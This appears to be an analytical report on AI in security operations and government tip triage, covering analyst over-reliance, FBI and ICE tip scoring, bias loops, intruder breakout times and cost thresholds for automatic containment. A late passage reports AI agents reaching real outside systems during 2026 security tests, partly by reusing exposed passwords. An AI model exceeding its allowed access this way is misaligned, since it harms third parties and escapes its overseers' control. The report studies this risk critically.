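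Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. The comparison was uncontrolled. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took by hand, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and estimated 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with it and estimated 8 without it for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. However, the recorded times include interruptions, so the real working time was probably shorter.

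*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a more direct comparison that two of the researchers had already tried. They worked through eight tickets both by hand and with the agent, and report an average time saving of about 40%. The order made a large difference, because they learned things in the first attempt that helped them in the second. The agent appeared to save 56% of the time when they worked by hand first, but only 4% when they used the agent first. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem and gives 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%. However, this leaves only four tickets on each side, and the people timing themselves had built the tool.

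### What analysts say and what they ask for

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They generally rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented facts and leaks of confidential data. They mainly feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack. Most wanted models to err towards false alarms and people to do the final check.

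A few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. Interviewees blamed tiredness, time pressure, a lack of expertise, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager said that when a tool works well, people could skip a review because it is easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions that nobody consciously delegated to it. These are volunteers' opinions, not measurements of behaviour. People may also be reluctant to admit to careless checking, so it could be more common than they reported.

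Records of actual use seem more reassuring at first. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. A later survey of research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), lists the main uses as understanding and writing computer commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%). Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of data and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, likewise reports in its summary, *AI cybersecurity study*, that analysts preferred evidence and context.

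But analysts had little chance to hand decisions to GPT-4. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command that someone pasted in, but it couldn't investigate an alert. The analysts had also volunteered, and a few sent a large share of the queries. The university study is a better guide to how people treat an agent that can investigate. Analysts in that study kept the agent's verdict on two-thirds of the tickets. CSIRO plans a follow-up using two years of data, which could show whether the eSentire analysts' habits changed.

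### Confidence scores and explanations

How an AI presents its answer affects how much people trust it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 34 non-experts tried to identify phishing emails and 24 tried to identify intrusions in network data, both alone and with a language model. The model's help improved their results overall, mainly by reducing false alarms on the emails and missed attacks in the network data. But people accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so a confident tone can lead people to accept mistakes.

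*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written explanation | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
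| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence score with an optional explanation | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

A counterfactual explains what would change the AI's answer, for example that an alert would get a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. Some displays also let people change such details and see the effect. People found this tiring, but they spent more time examining the evidence. They read the written explanations quickly and sometimes accepted them without question, and novices were especially likely to trust them too much. (Rajhans nevertheless recommends written explanations as the main display for junior analysts, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

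We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether a display helped people catch the AI's errors, because Rajhans doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations. A display could have scored well just because people who saw it accepted more of the correct recommendations. The study also had no group that worked without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the design advice as preliminary because the study was small. Evidence from real use is less encouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier deployment in which analysts made little use of an AI tool that explained its answers, and did not become more accurate.

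Even an honest confidence score can mislead if people don't consider the cost of each error. An analyst may close an alert with a 20% chance of being an attack because it is probably harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for the probability at which escalation becomes worthwhile:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

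Chowdhury and Tanvir report that badly presented confidence scores increase missed attacks, but they did not test this on people. They assumed that an analyst misled by the score would escalate alerts only at 70% or above, and compared this with escalating at 50%. Raising the threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so their result follows largely from that assumption. Calculating a threshold from the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms is still useful, because a display could show it beside the confidence score. For example, if a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, and the analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack.

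### Do analysts lose their skills?

An analyst needs skill and practice to catch an AI's mistakes, and regular use of AI may erode both. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began using it. They also cite a study of 666 people that linked heavier AI use to lower self-assessed critical thinking, but it does not show whether AI use weakened their thinking or whether people who think less critically use AI more.

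In cybersecurity, the loss of skill is still a prediction. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared it to the decline of map reading and feared a generation of staff who could not work without a language model. The risk is greatest for junior analysts, because they learn by investigating the routine alerts that agents are taking over. Some interviewees also said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If agents do the work that trains juniors, SOCs may eventually have fewer people able to check the agents.

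AI can also help people learn. Some participants in Tariq and colleagues' phishing experiment worked with the language model first and then alone, and the researchers found signs that they had learned from it. But each person judged only three emails in each part of a half-hour session, far too short a test to predict the effect of years of use. An executive in the interviews said a language-model assistant had made training new staff much faster, but gave no figures for how well they later worked on their own.

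The university SOC would be a good place to study the problem because most of its analysts are students who stay for one or two years, but the evidence from it so far is only suggestive. Managers limited the Companion to more experienced analysts, who would be less likely to overlook its errors, so the study has no evidence about beginners. One of the Companion's heaviest users said that it left more time for deeper analysis, and near the end of the study reported no longer working on tickets without it. The researchers did not test how well that analyst could still investigate an alert alone.

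## What goes wrong when AI ranks tips about people?

Software that ranks tips makes the same two kinds of error as software that sorts alerts, but agencies have fewer ways to find them. If a tip about a dangerous person gets a low score, the agency may discover the mistake only after an attack. The FBI has used software to score tips since 2019 and has not disclosed how often the scores are wrong.

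### How the FBI scores a tip

Americans who call or write to the FBI about a possible crime or attack reach its National Threat Operations Center. The centre received over two million calls and electronic tips in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 5,500 a day, according to the Department of Justice's 2027 budget request for the bureau. More than 6,800 of them concerned a threat to someone's life, and the centre referred these to FBI field offices and fusion centres. Its staff, called threat intake examiners, do preliminary research on each tip, judge its urgency and decide who should receive it.

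A 2023 Department of Justice inventory of AI uses describes the scoring, which has four steps:

1. An examiner writes a short synopsis of a call in a database called the Threat Intake Processing System. An electronic tip is already text.
2. A language-processing model reads the synopsis or the tip. The model learned from past tips and what reviewers recorded about them.
3. The model estimates the probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life, or if it leads to a referral to another agency or a draft entry in Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats.
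4. The tips with the highest scores go to the front of the queue for human review. This last step comes from an undated version of the inventory quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, an October 2024 investigation based partly on public records requests.

Suppose a caller says that a colleague has bought a gun and talked about bringing it to work on Friday. The model might give the examiner's synopsis of the call a score of 0.9 and rank it above hundreds of complaints about nuisance phone calls. If the examiner leaves the gun out of the synopsis, the score may fall, because it is based only on that text.

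The FBI has since automated more of the process. In a May 2026 op-ed quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), the bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote that AI tools now transcribe each call, draft a summary and search the database for related threats. Every tip also gets a lead value. If the scoring model uses the AI-drafted summary, an omission in that summary could lower the tip's score. Patel did not explain whether an examiner corrects the summary before the tip is scored.

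The budget figures give a rough base rate for the most serious tips. Examiners classed 6,800 in two million, or about 0.34%, as threats to life, though these were not confirmed plots. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a model gave high scores to 95% of these tips and to 1% of all others. About 6,460 threat-to-life tips and 19,900 others would get high scores, so roughly three in four high-scoring tips would not concern a threat to life. Another 340 threat-to-life tips a year, almost one a day, would get low scores.

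### Does a person read every tip?

Jacqueline Maguire, then the FBI's chief AI officer, said in October 2024 that "we continue to have a human assess every tip", as the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported. But according to the 2023 inventory, the FBI also scores social media posts directed to it and, because there are so many, forwards only those above a threshold for review.

Both statements can be true if the FBI counts a post as a tip only after it passes the threshold. The practice may also have changed between 2023 and Maguire's speech. If the practice has not changed, the software dismisses posts below the threshold without human review. The inventory gives neither the threshold nor the number of posts below it.

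Ranking can also do harm by delaying tips. Even if a person eventually reads every call synopsis, a warning about an attack planned for tomorrow comes too late if an examiner reads it in two days. The FBI has not published waiting times for low-scoring tips.

An email that FedScoop obtained suggests staff expected the scores to influence which tips they closed. In September 2019, an FBI IT specialist wrote about two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The specialist warned that the sample was very small, that colleagues should not expect the algorithm to catch everything, and that similar cases would undoubtedly occur once the system went live. MITRE had supplied the algorithms, which were already running on FBI servers.

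The FBI blacked out the word that described how the two tips had been marked, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were. The specialist expected the software to spare staff "multiple reviews on junk tips", so closing a tip may have meant ending its review after one person had read it, not dismissing it unread. It is also unclear from the email whether the FBI adopted that workflow unchanged. The bureau declined to answer FedScoop's questions, and its 2020 privacy assessment of the tip database did not mention AI.

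Officials have also described a safer use of the same technology. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in the FBI's Cyber Division, said in June 2024 that a model rereads the synopsis after a person has judged the tip, to check whether the person missed something, according to MeriTalk. Maguire said AI could flag tips that staff had handled differently from similar ones. When AI serves as a second reader, a false alarm takes up some of an examiner's time, and a miss leaves the original human decision in place. The gain may be limited, however, because the model learned from experienced examiners and may miss the same things they do.

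### What the latest inventory reveals

The Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory, posted in January 2026, lists 50 FBI uses, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, complained that many of the descriptions were vague. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the department classed nine FBI uses, including facial recognition and vehicle identification, as "high-impact", a category for which federal rules require extra safeguards. The department classed summarisation and transcription as low-impact.

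Neither account of the inventory mentions tip scoring. Patel's op-ed is more recent and describes the process more specifically, but it gives no thresholds or error rates. The department withholds some details that are sensitive for law enforcement, according to its *AI Inventory* page.

The low-impact label is questionable when a summary helps decide what an examiner reads. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* points out that a faulty triage tool can draw attention away from important details without anyone noticing, and a biased one can keep sending investigators towards the same kinds of people.

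The inventory is also out of date. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FBI's current chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, put the number of approved uses at 139. A spokesperson said the next annual inventory would include the additional approvals. Noyes also said a review board tests each use, but she gave no results.

### Did AI stop a school attack?

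Patel has credited AI with preventing two attacks on schools. In the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026), he says the FBI stopped "a school massacre in North Carolina" after using AI to triage a tip. The op-ed, excerpted in Fox News' *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents*, identifies the target as a preschool and says more cautiously that the process "helped" the FBI act quickly.

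The public evidence for this is Patel's own account. Landes reports in *FBI Director Kash Patel Claims AI Stopped School Shootings* that nobody has independently confirmed either case. Even if the FBI did stop a real plot, that would not show that it needed AI to do so. An examiner who heard about a planned attack on a preschool would probably have treated it as urgent without a score. To support the claim, the FBI would need to publish when the tip arrived, its score, how soon someone read it, and how long similar tips waited before the software was introduced.

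The New York case is even less clear. Patel said the tip came from "private-sector partners who are building out AI infrastructure". This could mean that an AI company reported something it had seen, not that the FBI's software picked the report out of a queue.

Patel's other statements about the technology are a reason for caution. In May 2026, Patel said the FBI had never used AI before the current leadership arrived, but the Justice Department's inventory dates the tip-scoring system to September 2019. In October, Patel instead spoke of two or three test uses in the bureau's earlier history, according to WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026), but the 2024 inventory had listed 19 uses.

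AI could still plausibly help the FBI handle tips faster. In the same interview, Patel said information that once took three days to pass between offices by phone now enters the database immediately. But a shared database could account for much of that improvement without any scoring, so the FBI would have to measure the effects of the database and the scoring separately to know what the AI contributed.

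### A language model for immigration tips

Since May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a newer kind of system, supplied by the technology company Palantir. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 AI inventory, a language model writes a short English summary of each tip submitted online, whatever language the tip is in. It also recommends a category from a fixed list used by Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch.

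| | FBI tip scoring | ICE tip processing |
|---|---|---|
| In use since | September 2019 | May 2025 |
| Training | Past reviewers' data | Commercial models, with no extra training on agency data |
| Output | Probability of lead value | English summary and recommended category |
| Effect on staff | Determines which tips they see first | Shapes their first impression and helps them find urgent categories |

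The ICE system's categories can affect which tips get priority, even though the system does not produce a score. DHS expects the categories to help staff act more quickly on tips in urgent categories. If the model puts a report of a kidnapping in a less urgent category, staff may take longer to respond to it. Limiting the model to a fixed list prevents it from inventing categories, but it can still choose the wrong one.

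The summary creates a different risk, because analysts read it before the details of the tip. It can leave out the writer's doubts or a quarrel between neighbours that might explain a false report. If the tip is in Spanish, an analyst can click a button to translate the full account, but will only do so if they suspect the summary is incomplete. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts became worse at spotting threats that the AI had wrongly cleared, and a reassuring summary could have a similar effect.

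The inventory classifies the system as "not high-impact", although it handles personal information. The entry does not report how often the summaries distort a tip or whether the model performs equally well in different languages. ICE could measure both by having bilingual staff compare a sample of summaries with the original tips.

### Why the errors stay hidden

A SOC can plant a simulated attack and check whether its software finds it. An agency can also plant fictional tips to test whether its software recognises an explicit threat. But such tips can't show which real people, described vaguely by worried relatives, would have become violent.

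Little research follows tips to their outcomes. NCITE, a DHS-funded research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, announced a study of about 75 to 100 suspicious activity reports from several American fusion centres in *Supporting Efficient and Effective Suspicious Activity Reporting* (September 2025). It expected the study to be the most comprehensive evaluation of the reporting process so far. The researchers will look for features that predict whether centres judge a report unfounded, forward it or elevate it. Because these outcomes are officials' decisions, the study could show which features make a report more likely to advance, but it might not establish whether the threat was real.

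Oversight after a referral is also incomplete. The FBI can open an "assessment", its lowest level of inquiry, before it has evidence for a full investigation. The audit office of the US Congress says that the FBI relies on staff to report breaches of the assessment rules, and that the FBI thinks this probably undercounts them (GAO, 2026). The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years.

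Because few tips have a known outcome, the FBI's scoring model learned from examiners' records. A model trained this way predicts what an examiner would do, not whether the threat is real. If examiners used to dismiss a certain kind of warning, the model will learn to give it a low score, and a test against the examiners' decisions would count that score as correct.

A threshold can turn a moderate bias into complete exclusion. Suppose that tips from named and anonymous callers are equally likely to be real, but examiners have referred 10% of tips from named callers and only 5% from anonymous ones. If nothing else distinguishes the tips, a model that learned this pattern perfectly would score them 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.07, the software would pass on every tip from a named caller and no anonymous tips, even though examiners had referred 5% of the anonymous ones.

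The same could happen with a person's religion, nationality or neighbourhood. Even with those fields removed, a synopsis can reveal the same information through a name, a language or a place of worship. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told FedScoop that the public needs to know whether the FBI's tool consistently moves tips about certain types of people to the front. The bureau has published nothing that would show whether it does.

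### How attention produces more reports

A biased ranking can also create data that seem to justify it. When police visit a home, neighbours may become suspicious and report more. A bulletin that tells officers to watch for a group will produce more reports about it, even if its members' behaviour has not changed.

Two hypothetical towns, Northtown and Southtown, have the same population and the same number of real threats. Residents of each town send in 50 tips a year, two of which concern real threats. The agency can follow up 50 tips a year in total. In the first year, it happens to choose 30 from Northtown and 20 from Southtown. It then trains a model on those choices, and the model ranks all Northtown tips above all Southtown tips because nothing else distinguishes them. Every five follow-ups in a town prompt one extra, harmless tip from that town the next year.

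| Year | Tips from Northtown | Tips from Southtown | Follow-ups in Northtown | Follow-ups in Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 56 | 54 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

By the third year, Northtown produces 20% more tips than Southtown, only because the agency gave it more attention. The record of confirmed threats is even more misleading. If the agency recognises every real threat it follows up, it will find on average about 4.7 threats in Northtown and 0.8 in Southtown over the three years, although each town had six. An official who checked the model against confirmed threats would conclude that it was right to favour Northtown.

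The imbalance grows because the model turns a small difference in past attention into a strict order of priority. If the agency had instead divided its second-year follow-ups in proportion to the tips from each town, it would have made about 25 in each, and the gap would have almost disappeared despite the extra tips. Following up a few low-ranked tips at random would reveal that Southtown had threats too, but it would delay some tips that looked more promising.

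A real model would use many details besides the town, so the effect would normally be weaker. No public evidence shows that the FBI's scores have caused such a loop, and the bureau has not released the data needed to rule it out.

### The fusion centres' record

American fusion centres were accused of poor judgement about which people to report long before they had modern AI. In 2012, a US Senate investigations subcommittee published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, which examined 610 draft intelligence reports from 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS never published 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules protecting privacy and civil liberties. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

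DHS and other defenders of the centres called the investigation outdated and misleading. They said it focused on reports sent to the federal government, while much of the centres' work is helping state and local police. The objection is fair if the report is used to judge everything the centres do. A centre that quickly identifies a suspect's car for a local detective is useful even if it never uncovers a terrorist plot.

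DHS's 2018 figures support part of the defenders' case, because other agencies sent the centres many requests and the FBI based some investigations on the centres' reports. But the figures do not show how many of those investigations found a real threat, or how many would have begun without the centres.

The Brennan Center's 2022 study argued that the benefits remained unproven while the harm to civil liberties continued. It criticised the centres for monitoring Muslims and political protesters, and blamed vague standards and weak federal oversight. The Brennan Center campaigns on these issues and selected cases of abuse, so its study cannot show what share of the centres' work is improper. It does show that the problems extended beyond the period the Senate investigated.

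Bulletins from the summer of 2026 show how a centre can mix warnings about crime with reports on lawful protest. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* published several about opponents of Flock, a company whose cameras read vehicle number plates. Some warnings had a criminal basis, as people had damaged or disabled a few dozen cameras and one Instagram user posted daily videos of doing so. But the bulletins also covered DeFlock, a project that maps the cameras and had organised a week of public meetings and marches. One Florida centre noted that 11 cities in the state had signed up.

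DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, told 404 Media that the project had never called for vandalism and that some accounts used its name without permission. Readers can easily lose sight of that distinction as bulletins circulate. A Florida centre passed on one written in Wisconsin, and 404 Media obtained it from a third centre in New Mexico. Such forwarding also makes circular reporting more likely.

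None of these sources shows that AI produced the bulletins. 404 Media does not report that AI found the posts, chose the targets or wrote the text, and people can do all three without AI. The bulletins are evidence about the centres' judgement, not about AI errors, but they would be risky training data. If a centre trained a model to find posts like those in its past bulletins, the model could learn to treat an invitation to a public meeting as a sign of a threat.

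## When should a defence system act without waiting for a person?

A defence system should act without waiting for a person when a mistaken action would cause little disruption and be easy to undo, and when a delay would probably let the intruder spread. Isolating a laptop usually meets both conditions. Shutting down a critical server by mistake is usually too disruptive, so a person should decide unless an attack is very likely or nobody can respond in time. The question is more pressing in a SOC, where many security products can cut off a computer or lock an account within seconds of an alert, than in a fusion centre, where software that ranks tips leaves the next step to an official.

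### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. Until then, a SOC can contain the attack by isolating one computer. The American security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, reporting an average of 1 hour 58 minutes (Columbus, *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, 2026). By 2024 the average for criminal groups was 48 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) put it at 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest case at 27 seconds. These averages leave out intruders who were stopped before they could move, so they probably make intruders look somewhat faster than they are.

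The fall began before generative AI was widely available. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the researcher who halted the WannaCry worm in 2017, notes that CrowdStrike's graph shows a steady decline from 2021, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI, but that doesn't show AI made the average intruder faster. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, has since described the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools", according to Columbus. Ordinary planning explains some of the acceleration. Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to a second group. The security company Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs its partners' malware in advance.

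The evidence that AI speeds up attacks is much stronger for 2026. CrowdStrike traced four campaigns that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes from the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an agent about 1,500. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said an agent completed an attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds. Because a decoy is meant to be attacked, that case doesn't show how an agent would fare against a defended network.

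Such attacks still seem to be a minority. Rapid7, another security company, reports that people drive most of the attacks it tracks, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) says that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defence. But the share of such attacks may be growing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says the attackers' tools are fast, cheap and thorough, but also noisy enough to detect easily, and that they exploit no new kinds of weakness.

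The Argentine and Amazon cases each gave defenders more than ten minutes, which is plenty for an automatic response but too little for most approvals. CrowdStrike now wants to replace breakout time as a measure, but its president, Michael Sentonas, exaggerates when he says there is "no gap left to measure".

### What waiting costs

A simple model shows how much a delay matters. Suppose that breakout takes 30 minutes on average and follows an exponential distribution, which means that an intruder who has not yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The probability that the intruder has spread by *t* minutes after the break-in is:

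probability of spread = 1 − e^(−t/30)

If the SOC detects the break-in at once and a person takes ten minutes to approve containment, the intruder has already spread in 28% of cases. If approval takes an hour, this rises to 86%. The table shows results for other average times to spread, including a hypothetical five minutes for attacks run entirely by agents.

| Average breakout time | Spread after 1 minute | Spread after 10 minutes | Spread after 60 minutes |
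|---|---|---|---|
| 118 minutes (CrowdStrike's 2018 report) | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| 48 minutes (2024) | 2% | 19% | 71% |
| 30 minutes (close to 2025) | 3% | 28% | 86% |
| 5 minutes (invented) | 18% | 86% | almost 100% |

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and dealing with it within 60, a rule Meyers calls "kind of dead". In this model, a SOC that took the full hour would have been too late in 40% of cases at the 2018 average, and in 86% at roughly today's average.

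The share of intruders who spread within ten minutes depends on how breakout times are distributed, as well as on their average. If half of all intruders took one minute on average and the other half 59 minutes, the overall average would still be 30, but 58% would have spread after ten minutes instead of 28%. CrowdStrike's published averages don't show which pattern is closer to the truth. If agents carried out a growing share of attacks, breakout times would move towards the worse pattern.

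Approval is also only part of the delay. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published its response times for an attack in September 2026 that AI agents carried out after the initial break-in. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes, the first response another 19 hours, and containment nine hours more. Faster detection could therefore have saved at most 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours. The volunteers had to gather in person and work out a containment plan, so a company with staff on duty should respond faster.

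MalwareTech argues that companies have the same problem in a milder form. In many, the SOC raises the alarm but other departments decide what to disconnect, which can take days. If that decision takes even 30 minutes, an average intruder can outrun a SOC that triages alerts in milliseconds. Such a company would gain little from an AI agent that only sorts alerts, and more from agreeing beforehand which machines the SOC, or its software, may isolate without asking.

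### How sure does the system have to be?

Speed is a reason to act early but not a reason to act on every alert. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of acting when it is not, and *L* the loss that acting averts when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the action is wrong only if the activity is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The system should therefore act when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

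p > C / (C + L)

The threshold for acting without a person comes from the same calculation as the threshold for escalating an alert, with different costs. Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of $1 million. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, the system should isolate it whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.02%, or about one in 5,000. If wrongly shutting down a critical server costs $500,000, the probability has to be above 33%.

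*L* has to be the net saving. If the shutdown costs $500,000 in a real attack too, and the attack would otherwise have cost $1 million, the action saves only $500,000 and the threshold rises to 50%.

The system can usually ask a person instead of doing nothing. Suppose a reviewer who never makes mistakes will answer in ten minutes. Waiting then loses the $1 million only if the intruder spreads before the answer arrives, which happens in 28% of attacks. Replacing *L* with 28% of *L* gives the probability above which the system should act without waiting.

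| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold if nobody can review | Threshold if a reviewer answers in 10 minutes | Threshold if a reviewer answers in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Shut down a critical server | $500,000 | 33% | 64% | 37% |

A quick reviewer helps a great deal with the server but very little with the laptop. Waiting an hour for a reviewer is nearly as bad as having none, so requiring approval at three in the morning makes sense only if someone is awake to give it. Real reviewers also make mistakes, as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did. These mistakes make waiting less valuable and lower the thresholds towards those in the first column.

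Current triage agents could easily meet the threshold for isolating a laptop. If one alert in 1,000 is real, about 8% of the alerts that AIDA escalates would be attacks. That is far above the 0.02% needed to isolate a laptop but well below the 33% needed to shut down a server.

The $1 million is the weakest number in the calculation, because most real alerts, such as those from a scan of a web server, would never lead to a loss of that size. *L* should be the average loss averted for that type of alert. In a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, three of them real, AIDA would make about 35 wrong isolations a day if it isolated a laptop at every escalation, at a cost of $7,000. That is worth paying if each real alert it catches saves more than about $2,400 on average. Isolation would almost certainly save that much after an alert about stolen administrator passwords, but probably not after a routine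 scan.

### Undoing an action, and repeating a mistake

The harm from a wrong action depends largely on how fast someone can reverse it. If the system takes the accountant's laptop offline at noon and a technician reconnects it at one, the company loses an hour of work. The harm is much greater if this happens on a Friday evening and nobody reads the accountant's complaint until Monday. It also depends on what the machine is used for, since an identical laptop might control equipment in an operating theatre.

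MalwareTech is scornful of AI-run SOCs but strongly favours automatic isolation for alerts that are rarely false. The essay's main example is credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored passwords or their hashes from a computer's memory. Staff hardly ever trigger such an alert by accident. A company can reconnect a computer and unlock an account, but "you can't un-ransom a network". MalwareTech adds that almost every product that monitors laptops and servers can already isolate them automatically without generative AI, but that many companies send these alerts to analysts anyway.

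The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The threshold formula covers impact, criticality and reversibility reasonably well because all three affect *C*, but it handles reach badly because it treats every decision as separate.

An analyst who misjudges an alert isolates one computer. A faulty rule can isolate every computer that runs the same harmless program. If that happens to 5,000 laptops, simple multiplication gives a cost of $1 million, but the true cost would be higher, because no colleagues would be left online to cover the work. One remedy is a limit on how many machines the system may isolate before a person has to approve more. The limit has a price, since a worm really can infect many machines at once. MalwareTech recalls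 that the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. A company might reasonably accept that risk on most of its network, given that attacks by human intruders usually begin with one machine. (An attacker who knows the rules could also trigger isolations on purpose, which the next section takes up.)

Reversibility is also the main reason not to apply the formula to tips about people, since a police visit can't be undone with a click. If an agency valued a prevented attack at $10 million and put the cost of a police visit at $1,000, the threshold would be 0.01%, and officers could justify visiting someone on a tip with a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. But the $1,000 covers only the officers' time. It leaves out the visited person's fear, their neighbours' suspicion and the entry in a police database.

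### When the defence does the damage

The largest failure of defensive software so far was an error repeated across many machines. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its security software on Windows computers around the world. The file made the software try to read a 21st value when only 20 were available, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines then cancelled thousands of flights.

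A faulty automated update caused the crashes in this case. No AI made a decision, and the software had not mistaken a harmless program for an attack. But the case shows how hard it can be to reverse an action that was easy to take. CrowdStrike could withdraw the file from its servers, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The company had sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, the crashes would have revealed the fault within minutes.

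False detections have caused similar damage on a smaller scale. On 21 April 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, for a virus. The software removed the file from many computers running Windows XP, which then lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. In January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts from Windows menus and taskbars because they matched a rule against malicious Office macros. The programs remained, and Microsoft issued a script to recreate some of the shortcuts. In terms of the threshold formula, both products acted as if *p* were close to 1 when there was no attack. A system with the right threshold can still do harm if its estimate of *p* is badly wrong for thousands of machines at once.

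Another danger is that agents may act on systems that nobody meant them to touch. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, discusses an incident in AISI's testing. The testers had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, and human review helped limit the damage.

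Those agents had instructions to attack, so the incidents provide little evidence of how often a defensive agent would exceed its task. They do show that describing a task to an agent does not reliably keep it within that task. An agent that can disable accounts and change firewall rules has powers that an intruder would want, and if it misidentifies the network it is defending, it could use them on a supplier or a customer. The NCSC issued interim advice on autonomous agents in August. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* links the advice to concern about agents that act beyond their remit, especially where they can reach external networks or affect third parties.

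### How automatic containment performs

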